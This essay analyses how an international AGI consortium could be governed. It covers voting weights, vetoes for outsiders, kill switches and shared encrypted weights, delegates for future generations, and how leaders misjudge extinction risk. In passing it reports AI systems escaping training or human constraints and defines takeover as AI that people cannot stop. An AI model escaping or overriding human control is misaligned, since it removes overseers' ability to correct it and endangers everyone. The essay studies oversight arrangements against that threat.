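MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published, has the most detailed rules. Countries vote in proportion to their equity, and only those that have supplied more than 1 percent of the investment sit on the board of governors. Companies can buy equity but not votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone with its 52 percent. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founders.

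Starting a larger training run isn't on the list of major decisions. The list includes choosing a company to build the AI, setting limits on the AI's values, deploying a model and releasing its weights (the numbers needed to run it). But the draft treaty requires a "responsible scaling policy" that two thirds of the votes must approve. Such policies set out the safeguards a developer needs before it builds a more powerful model. The other members would therefore have a say in the conditions for scaling up, but the United States might be able to decide on its own whether the project had met them. Its partners could reply that deciding this is part of enforcing the organization's agreements, which is on the list.

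A supermajority vote by MacAskill's board on whether to deploy a system would come too late if the system escaped during training. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that checking a finished system isn't enough, because an advanced AI could improve rapidly during training. They want someone to be able to abort a training run partway through.

The two-thirds rule may also be weaker than it looks, because the draft doesn't specify whether to count all equity or only voting equity.

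| Equity counted | US share | Support the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, before anyone else buys in | 52% | 14.7 of the other founders' 15 points |
| Only voting equity, before anyone else buys in | 78% | None |
| Only voting equity, after countries buy the remaining 23% | 58% | 8 of the others' 38 points |

If all equity counts, nearly every founder has a veto at the start. If only voting equity counts, the United States can reach two thirds alone, and only the requirement for six founders restrains it. That requirement is in MacAskill's summary of the proposal but not in the draft treaty.

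MacAskill reserves a tenth of the equity for countries in good standing, but those shares don't seem to carry votes, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. Even if they did, India and China would get about 1 percent each, and no other outside country would get more than a quarter of 1 percent.

MacAskill also gives the founders physical controls. Each founding government would have access to a kill switch for the project's data centers. Each would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six founders would have to agree to unlock them. These controls could stop a reckless American president more reliably than a vote. But MacAskill says in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept the kill switches. He suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be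 able to destroy its own. Neither arrangement would let outsiders disable any of the chips.

Other proposals are vaguer. Hausenloy and colleagues promise that states joining MAGIC could "meaningfully influence" the direction of AI, but set out no voting rules. Belfield leaves final decisions to the United States and would sort the allies into tiers by how much they pay. The Oxford Martin School leaves the voting rules of its partnership of bridge powers to the founding states, but wants appointed leaders who can act quickly without waiting for consensus. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes an international organization to control computing power, with a streamlined decision process modeled on that of the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s.

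### Votes weighted by clout

In the AI Futures Project's scenario for Plan A, nations ban a training practice everywhere when "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers it unsafe. The leaders of the United States and China first bargain, threaten and yell at each other. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this isn't a decision procedure. States sign agreements partly to replace such contests with fixed rules, as they did with the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. Its author also thinks a procedure would be hard to agree on, because any rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give smaller countries the deciding vote.

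If influence depended on computing power, the United States could outvote all other countries combined. The Oxford Martin School put the US share of the world's computing power at about 75 percent in November 2025, with 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the European Union. Weighting by population instead would give the United States 4 percent of the influence. Bargaining power also comes from trade, minerals and weapons, so each country's actual influence would be somewhere between the two, but a small, poor country would have almost none on any measure except population.

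Plan A aims to spread power over AI across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), which might make the weights less lopsided over time. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Plan A scenario, describes sharing all AI research as the main way governments would settle on rules. Outsiders who could read that research would at least know what to object to.

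Whether the project stops or continues when countries disagree may matter more to outsiders than their share of the votes. Under the clout rule, a dangerous practice stays legal until a majority bans it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, instead bans training runs above a fixed size and lets the United States and China each veto a higher limit. Other countries may join the debate only by invitation. They would have even less formal say than under Plan A, but they might be safer, because the ban would stay in place if the two powers disagreed. Nobody would build superintelligence under the treaty, so it is an alternative to a consortium, but a consortium could adopt the same default for each increase in scale.

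### What other organizations have given the weaker side

The original Intelsat shows that junior partners can gain influence over time. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 percent of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent from other members, which required some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5 percent if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 percent between them, so the Europeans couldn't block these decisions permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent and added an assembly with one vote per country.

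MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Waiting nine years for a fairer share of the votes did little harm in the case of a satellite network, but an AI consortium might cross its most dangerous thresholds while the temporary treaty was still in force.

Intelsat's members were all part of the project, whereas the Espoo Convention, which mostly European governments signed in 1991, covers people outside a project. A state planning something like a nuclear power plant must warn any neighbors it could seriously harm, consult them and take account of their comments, but it still makes the decision. Lithuania complained when Belarus built a nuclear plant about 50 kilometers from the Lithuanian capital, and in 2019 the convention's parties found that Belarus had broken the rules by failing to adequately justify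 its choice of site. Belarus still started the plant in 2020. Lithuania stopped buying Belarusian electricity, which it could have done without the convention.

Reserved seats have had a little more effect. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has 35 members. The outgoing board picks 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and all the member states elect the other 22 by a regional formula. When rich countries and private donors proposed a reserve of nuclear fuel for countries whose suppliers cut them off, many developing countries suspected that the aim was to make them give up producing their own. Those with seats on the board held up the proposal in 2009, and the board passed it in December 2010 only with an assurance that countries would keep the right to produce their own fuel.

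But a seat can give a country very little influence. At the IMF, votes depend on financial contributions, and important decisions need 70 or 85 percent of them. According to *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025), nine of the IMF's 191 members are enough to pass a decision on its board of governors. Every state can take part in United Nations debates on AI, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that their involvement depends on their interest in the subject, the procedural rules and how many diplomats they can spare. A country with no one qualified to read a consortium's safety case would have trouble using a vote on it.

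Developing countries began to oppose weighted voting in the 1960s and ask for voting by blocs instead, according to *Lit review of some international organisations*. They later got something close to this in two environmental funds. Seven developing and seven developed countries run the Montreal Protocol's fund, and if they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, requires support from 60 percent of its participants and from donors who provide 60 percent of the money.

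Developing countries won these double majorities because they had leverage. China and India had refused to join the original ozone treaty without financial help, and both joined within about two years of the 1990 deal that created the fund. Donors' money still gave them influence afterward. In 2005, the Global Environment Facility adopted a formula for dividing its funds that the United States had pressed for, even though many developing countries opposed it and had the votes to block it.

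None of these bodies let poorer countries block a rich country's dangerous project. The best examples of such a veto come from within countries. Swedish law normally lets a municipality refuse a nuclear waste repository. The nuclear industry spent years winning over two candidates, and in 2009 it promised them investments worth up to 2 billion kronor, with three quarters going to the one not chosen. The council of the chosen municipality, Östhammar, agreed in 2020. The US Congress gave Nevada a veto over Yucca Mountain but kept the power to override it. It did so in 2002, about three months after the governor used the veto. The project stalled anyway after Harry Reid, a senator from Nevada, became Senate majority leader. If a consortium's members could override an outsiders' veto as easily, outsiders would do better with a powerful ally on its board.

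### A veto in the running example

Suppose the consortium has a ten-seat board, a launch needs two thirds of the votes, and the members give outsiders three seats. The members still have the seven votes they need, so they would still accept an extinction risk of up to 33 percent. A fourth seat would let outsiders block the launch, and the limit would fall to the 9 percent that outsiders accept for themselves. A small minority of seats gives outsiders information and a chance to argue their case, but it changes the decision only if they persuade some members.

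Members could instead change their own incentives by sharing the gains. Success is worth 140 units in total, so an equal division would give each of the hundred people 1.4 units. The ten members would then gain 14 units and risk losing 100, and their limit would be 14/114, or 12 percent. This is the same as the limit when everyone counts, so outsiders wouldn't need a vote.

| Who decides, and who gains | Extinction | Disaster mostly among outsiders |
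|---|---|---|
| Members alone, gains as before | 33% | 83% |
| Members alone, gains shared equally | 12% | 58% |
| Outsiders can veto | 9% | 9% |
| Outsiders can veto, and members can pay them to agree | 12% | 13% |

Sharing works less well for the disaster that mostly hits outsiders, because members have so little to lose that they would still accept a 58 percent risk. A veto works in both cases because it doesn't depend on what members stand to lose.

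However, a veto alone makes the consortium slightly too cautious. At an extinction risk of 10 percent, going ahead would have an expected value of 26 units for the hundred people in total, but outsiders would expect to lose 9 and would veto it. The members expect to gain 35, so they could promise outsiders 10 of their 50 units if the launch succeeded. Outsiders would then break even on average, and members would expect to gain 26 units. With equal sharing, members would expect to gain only 2.6. Selfish members should therefore prefer giving outsiders a veto to giving them an equal share, as long as outsiders don't demand too much in return for their consent.

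Outsiders may prefer the veto too. They would use it before the consortium had its powerful new system, whereas a share of the profits would come afterward, and they would have to trust the members to pay it. They would also have to trust the members to make any later payment for their consent, so they would be wise to ask for some of it in advance.

The veto needn't end the project if research is making the system safer. In the earlier version of the example where research removes about a quarter of the remaining risk each year, selfish members would launch after eleven and a half years, at a risk of 3 percent. An outsiders' veto would delay the launch until the sixteenth year, when the risk would be 0.8 percent.

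### Would outsiders vote for caution?

Outsiders might use their votes to speed up the consortium. People in poor countries have more to gain from cheap medical advice, better schooling and economic growth than people who already have all three. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) compares statements on AI governance and finds that groups of mostly rich democracies emphasize human rights, while China's initiatives emphasize development, sovereignty and wider access. Stanford's *AI Index 2025* reports an Ipsos survey in which 83 percent of people in China and 80 percent in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The survey didn't measure what risk of extinction people would accept, but its results give some reason to doubt that outsiders would be more cautious.

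In the example, outsiders are more cautious than members only because they gain so little from success. If outsiders stood to gain more than members, members would be the more cautious group. Giving outsiders a vote would still be fairer, but it would make the consortium more cautious only if the consortium planned to keep most of the benefits for itself.

Outsiders' governments might also sell their votes. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that American aid to a country rises by an average of 59 percent while it has a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. If members compensate the people at risk, as in the last row of the table, the result is close to the best one for everyone, but paying officials instead leaves the risk to those people unchanged. At an extinction risk of 20 percent, members expect to gain 20 units and outsiders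 to lose 108. If members could buy outside governments' consent by paying those governments' leaders 5 units, they would still gain 15.

Giving each outside country its own veto would be worse than giving outsiders a single veto as a group. At an extinction risk of 5 percent, members and outsiders as a group would both gain from going ahead, and the project would be worth 42.5 units to the members. But if five countries each had a veto and demanded 10 units, the total of 50 would exceed the project's value to the members, who would abandon a launch that was good for almost everyone. Requiring the consent of a majority or two thirds of outside countries would avoid this, though it would let most of them outvote the few that were most exposed.

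The strongest states would probably resist any system in which others could outvote them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how states might vote on rules built into AI chips, and predicts that each major state would demand enough votes to block a change, for fear that the others would unite against it. They might drop that demand if they were unsure enough which of them would end up in the minority. This suggests that outsiders should ask for votes before any country is sure it will lead the project.

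### Who would speak for people not yet born?

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can review what public bodies do and recommend changes, but can't block a decision. Public bodies must try to follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport that would have cost well over a billion pounds, and the Welsh government canceled it in 2019. The first minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much difference Howe made.

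These offices are also easy to remove, since the people they protect can't complain. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse after one five-year term. Hungary demoted its ombudsman for future generations to a deputy in 2012.

A court has had a clearer effect. In 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law was partly unconstitutional, because it allowed so many emissions before 2030 that the cuts needed later might severely restrict people's freedom. Within months, parliament raised the target for cutting emissions by 2030 from 55 to 65 percent and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. But the people who won the case were young and already alive, and the court said that future generations as such have no individual rights under the constitution. It also rejected complaints from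 people in Bangladesh and Nepal, though it left open whether Germany owes them some protection. If a consortium's courts followed this example, they would protect members' children better than outsiders or anyone born in later centuries.

Suppose a consortium went further and gave future people a delegate with a vote. Unlike a country's delegate, who can ask a government for instructions, this delegate could not ask future people what they want. The right vote would depend on how much a successful scale-up would protect future people from other dangers, so two honest delegates could vote in opposite ways because they disagreed about the chance of a nuclear war.

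The founding treaty could reduce this problem by giving the delegate a narrower job. It might set a maximum risk of extinction and let the delegate block any launch that an independent review finds would exceed it. Or it might let the delegate postpone a launch by a year or two but not forbid it, which would limit the harm from a delegate who was too cautious. Members of the High Authority, the Coal and Steel Community's executive, had to act independently and take no instructions from their governments. A delegate for the future would need at least that much independence, as well as a term of office and a budget that the consortium's members couldn't reduce.

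### Leverage without a seat

Some countries without a vote could still influence the consortium by withholding what it needs. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced AI chips are each dominated by a single company, and that these companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Four of the five countries would be founders in MacAskill's plan, so this would mostly give members leverage over one another. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, but suggests that Taiwan might get equity at a reduced price in return for its chip factories.

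Chips could also be designed to give non-members a veto. Belfield describes a design in which a large training run can't begin until every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. He proposes this to stop countries from diverting chips, but a group of outside states that held one of the keys could withhold its signature to block a run it thought too dangerous. The members would have to agree to this before they made the chips.

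In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a cruder veto. They argue that if one state seems close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and bombing data centers if necessary. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Such a threat could make a consortium pause, but only if rivals could see what it was doing and its members believed those rivals would act.

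Only a few outsiders could make that threat, and they would use it for their own purposes. China or Russia might call off an attack in return for access to the finished system. The consortium could then launch at a level of risk acceptable to its members and one more great power, leaving the rest of the world in as much danger as before.

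## Do decision-makers see the stakes at their full size?

Votes, liability and shared profits can make a consortium more careful only if the people in charge know what they are risking. A loss that members don't expect won't deter them, even if it is their own death.

In the running example, the ten members would accept an extinction risk of up to 33 percent if they judged it correctly. The table shows the highest actual risk they would accept if they underestimated one part of the calculation.

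| What members underestimate | They see half of it | They see a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of extinction | 67% | Any risk |
| What they would lose | 50% | 83% |
| How much their own launch adds to the expected loss | 50% | 83% |

The last row describes members who think that a rival would probably launch an equally dangerous system if they didn't, and that they would gain nothing from the rival's success. Underestimating the probability of disaster does the most harm, because it also makes success look more likely.

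These mistakes hurt the members themselves. If the actual risk is 50 percent, they lose an expected 25 units by launching, so they have a selfish reason to get the facts right. But accurate beliefs would only lower their limit back to 33 percent, not to the 12 percent that suits all living people.

### Is the danger real?

Some influential people think the probability of an AI catastrophe is close to zero. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is "a profound category error", because evolution hasn't given AI a drive to survive. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that such warnings were "complete B.S.", arguing that the language models of the time couldn't really reason or plan.

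LeCun's argument has held up less well than Andreessen's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. These results don't rebut Andreessen's argument, because a system can be brilliant at mathematics without wanting to take over.

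President Trump is the most important skeptic, because the United States would lead almost every proposed consortium. In September 2026 he called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president (The New Daily, 2026, *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed is 'high IQ president'*). A week later he posted that the danger was "more of a Hoax" than climate change, but he also promised "We will be careful" and said that law enforcement would rein AI in if necessary (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*). The next day, at the United Nations, he rejected global control of AI (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*).

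In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, took nearly the opposite view. It warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If the two governments shared control of a consortium, as in Plan A, they might disagree from the start about whether AI posed risks that called for caution.

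Leaders' public statements don't reliably show what they believe. Trump says that the United States is ahead and that he won't "stifle Growth", so he has a reason to understate the danger. If China is behind, it would benefit from a slower race, which gives it a reason to exaggerate the danger.

Other people take the danger seriously but expect researchers to solve the problem in time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that controlling superintelligence is "a solvable problem", but that things could "very easily go off the rails" if progress were very fast. In 2023, OpenAI announced that it aimed to solve the main technical challenges within four years, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Such optimism supports a pause more than a launch, because if safety research is about to succeed, little would be lost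 by waiting for it.

### Would the loss be so bad?

A few people expect AI to replace humanity and don't regard that as a tragedy. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, said in a 2023 talk that "we should not resist succession". In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Google's co-founder Larry Page arguing that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and accusing Elon Musk of prejudice in favor of his own species. Neither Sutton nor Page was calling for anyone to be killed.

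If AI successors were as valuable as human descendants, human extinction would still kill everyone alive but would no longer eliminate the value of the future. In the version of the example that counts future people, this would raise the acceptable risk from 1.4 percent back to 12 percent. Whether that reasoning is mistaken depends partly on whether such systems would have experiences and lives worth living, which nobody knows.

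Cash (2026), in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, worries that Trump has picked up similar language from the technology industry when he calls AI "superior intelligence". But people can think AI is superior and still not want it to replace them.

Leaders might also expect to survive a disaster that kills other people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics and land in California that he could fly to, but in 2023 he told an interviewer that none of it would help if AGI went wrong. The expectation of surviving is more dangerous in the case of an engineered pandemic because it is partly true. A shelter offers more protection against a pandemic than against AGI, and governments already have bunkers for their leaders.

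Some leaders in the nuclear age have publicly played down mass death. In 1955, Mao Zedong said that blowing up the Earth would mean little to the universe, though it "might be a major event for the solar system". Vladimir Putin said in 2018 that if Russia suffered a nuclear attack and retaliated, Russians would go to heaven as martyrs while the attackers would simply die. Both men were trying to show that threats wouldn't frighten them, so we can't tell how literally they meant these remarks. Belief in an afterlife can also make leaders more careful if they expect God to judge them for the deaths they cause.

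### Would someone else build it anyway?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Altman reasoned the same way in a 2015 email to Musk, writing that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Anthropic similarly argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier.

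This argument can be sound, as it is for the racing states in Tan's model, but it can also make ambition look like duty. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested the cynical explanation that anyone who controlled a superintelligence would be enormously powerful, though he added that he didn't know the developers' motives.

A consortium that prevented others from training such systems would make the excuse false, which is an important advantage over a race. Its members could still use the excuse by claiming that the ban was about to collapse. They would believe this more easily if outsiders couldn't show them otherwise, so inspections that prove other countries are complying would help keep members honest about their own responsibility.

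### How denial spreads through a group

Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models a group whose members care about how hopeful they feel now as well as how things turn out. They all see the same news about a joint project. When it is bad, each member can either accept it and stop work, or explain it away, feel better for a while and carry on doing harm.

An invented example shows how a group can get stuck. If everyone works on a project, it is worth 10 to each person after good news and minus 10 after bad news. Half of that comes from a person's own work and half from everyone else's. Each person gives up 1 by working, and good news is 80 percent likely. Someone who ignores bad news and works anyway therefore loses 6, which is the 1 given up by working plus 5 for their own half of the damage.

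What they gain in hope depends on what the others do:

- **If everyone else accepts the bad news,** the others stop work, so a realist expects 0. A person who manages to believe the news was good expects 10. Denial adds 10 units of hope.
- **If everyone else denies it,** a realist knows that the others' work is about to cost them 5. A person in denial knows that people in this group always remember the news as good, so they fall back on the average, which is 6. Denial adds 11 units of hope.

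If a unit of hope is worth 0.57 units of final outcome, denial brings a gain of 5.7 in the realistic group and 6.3 in the deluded one, and a loss of 6 in both. People therefore face or deny the facts depending on what the others in their group do, even though they all saw the same evidence and learn nothing from each other.

Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It happens only when other people's mistakes make the truth more frightening. If their misplaced optimism were helpful, the bad news would be easier to face. It also depends on how hard it is to escape the results of those mistakes. If only a fifth of each person's outcome depended on the others, everyone in the example would accept the bad news whatever the others did. When people's outcomes are tied together closely enough, worse news can push a realistic group into denial.

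A project that might kill everyone fits these conditions well, because a state's people would still be exposed to the risk if it left the consortium. The consortium's leading member, which would be the United States in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", would also have more influence over beliefs than the others. Bénabou shows that subordinates tend to adopt a leader's realism or denial, because the leader's mistakes can hurt them far more than theirs can hurt the leader.

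There is good evidence that individuals deceive themselves in this way. Bénabou cites experiments in which people adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news about their IQ ranking. He also cites a study of managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than lawyers or analysts in other fields, which suggests that their optimism was sincere. The evidence for whole organizations consists mainly of case studies, such as those of NASA's two space shuttle disasters. The model also assumes that everyone can recognize bad news, but AI researchers often disagree about what a worrying test result means.

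### Would nine governments judge better than one?

A group can also correct its members' mistakes. Suppose each of MacAskill's nine founders has a 35 percent chance of misjudging whether a launch is safe. The table compares ways of deciding.

| Who decides | Chance that a dangerous launch goes ahead | Chance that a safe launch goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nine separate developers, any of which can launch | 98% | Over 99% |
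| One government | 35% | 65% |
| A majority of nine independent judges | 17% | 83% |
| Six of nine independent judges | 5% | 61% |
| Nine governments that all trust the same assessment | 35% | 65% |

Without a consortium, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Joint control removes it, but a consortium does better than a single government only if its members form their judgments independently and vote according to them.

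Consortium members would find it hard to judge the risk independently. They would probably get their information from the same engineers, who want the project to succeed, and they would all have spent heavily on it. Governments that thought the project too dangerous might never have joined. Each member could instead send its own experts to examine the system and submit a sealed estimate of the risk before hearing anyone else's. Some of these experts should come from states with no share in the profits, because the people running a project can easily end up judging it themselves, as happened when CERN chose its own reviewers.

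Bénabou's model gives a reason to set up such procedures early. When other people's denial is harmful, the group is better off on average if it commits in advance to protecting dissenters and whistleblowers, because once bad news arrives, everyone may prefer not to hear it. The members could guarantee these protections in the founding treaty, while they still want them.

### What insiders and the public expect

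Many people inside AI companies see the danger clearly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as AI systems that "call the shots" and that people can't stop. Christiano thinks a takeover would probably kill many people but wouldn't necessarily cause extinction.

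Yet the companies keep building. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for an industry-wide slowdown and outside audits. People who believe the warnings may still feel they can't stop alone. Christiano said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, so persuading the remaining skeptics could matter a great deal.

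But believing in the danger wouldn't be enough to restrain selfish members. In the running example, they would still go ahead if they believed the true risk of extinction was 10 percent.

People who build AI also expect more from it. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees. They found that 91 percent of the staff but only 39 percent of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. They asked about AI's capabilities and did not ask about catastrophe. Higher expectations can make people more worried about AI, but can also lead them to expect larger gains. If the ten members expected to gain 150 units instead of 50, they would accept an extinction risk of 60 percent.

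Experts are much more optimistic than the public about whether AI will do good overall. Wiblin describes the gap as "night and day" in a summary of an interview with Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent of the 1,770 American adults in an October 2025 YouGov survey thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. But 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In Anthropic's survey of about 52,000 Americans, the most common fear was losing jobs.

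### How bad do people think extinction is?

People can accept that extinction is possible and still underestimate what it would destroy. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with a version of Parfit's thought experiment. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those participants then chose which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or the one between 80 percent and everyone dying. Participants who chose the second judged extinction to be uniquely bad.

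The experiment included 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Some participants saw a different version of the question. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
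|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | | |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Survivors' descendants get a very long, wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and forget the future. In the standard version of their study, the first 80 percent of deaths seem worse to people than the last 20 percent. The versions about zebras and sterility draw less attention to the victims, although the effect of sterility in the American sample was too small to be statistically clear.

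The standard answers imply that most people consider extinction at most twice as bad as a catastrophe that kills 80 percent. In the running example, 80 deaths are a loss of 800 units, so extinction would be a loss of no more than 1,600. The acceptable risk would then be at least 8 percent, far above the 1.4 percent that follows from giving future people their full 9,000 units. A government that followed its voters' first reaction would therefore give the future at most a little weight.

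Simply reminding people about the long term more than doubled the share in both countries, so a consortium could improve its decisions by requiring its board to consider the long term explicitly. Promising a wonderful future had an even larger effect, but the experiment assumed that humanity would reach that future unless it went extinct. If leaders believe that only AI can bring it about, that promise also gives them a reason to hurry.

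Even people who think extinction is likely may not act to prevent it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked American and Chinese participants to estimate the chance of extinction this century from any cause. The median answers were 5 percent for Americans and 15 percent for Chinese participants. But when asked how high the risk would have to be before preventing extinction should be society's top priority, the median answers were 30 and 40 percent.

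In another of their experiments, Americans first considered how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the median probability at which they would give human extinction top priority from 20 to 9.5 percent. But it barely changed how they divided resources between extinction risks and problems such as healthcare. A short course in weighing probabilities against consequences didn't change people's priorities either. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes better information alone will make governments careful, though deciding how to spend a budget is different from deciding whether to launch a dangerous system.

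### What if the skeptics are right?

The risk may be small. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control. The alarming estimates are based on judgment, since there is no record of past AI takeovers. People who worry about AI are also more likely to work on its safety, so safety researchers' opinions aren't a fair sample. And a company may impress investors by calling its product dangerously powerful.

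Alarm can cause harm too. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany had set aside any large-scale effort by 1942. A consortium that exaggerated a rival's progress might likewise take risks to beat a rival that wasn't competing. An earlier version of *Groupthink* (Bénabou 2009) also describes groups that sink into fatalism. People who are certain of disaster have no reason to take precautions.

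In the running example, suppose the skeptics put the risk of extinction at 5 percent and the alarmed put it at 40 percent. If the skeptics are right, the hundred living people lose an expected 83 units by stopping forever. If the alarmed are right, they lose an expected 316 units by going ahead. Going ahead is good for the hundred people only if the skeptics have at least a 79 percent chance of being right. The ten members, thinking only of themselves, would go ahead if they gave the skeptics a 20 percent chance of being right.
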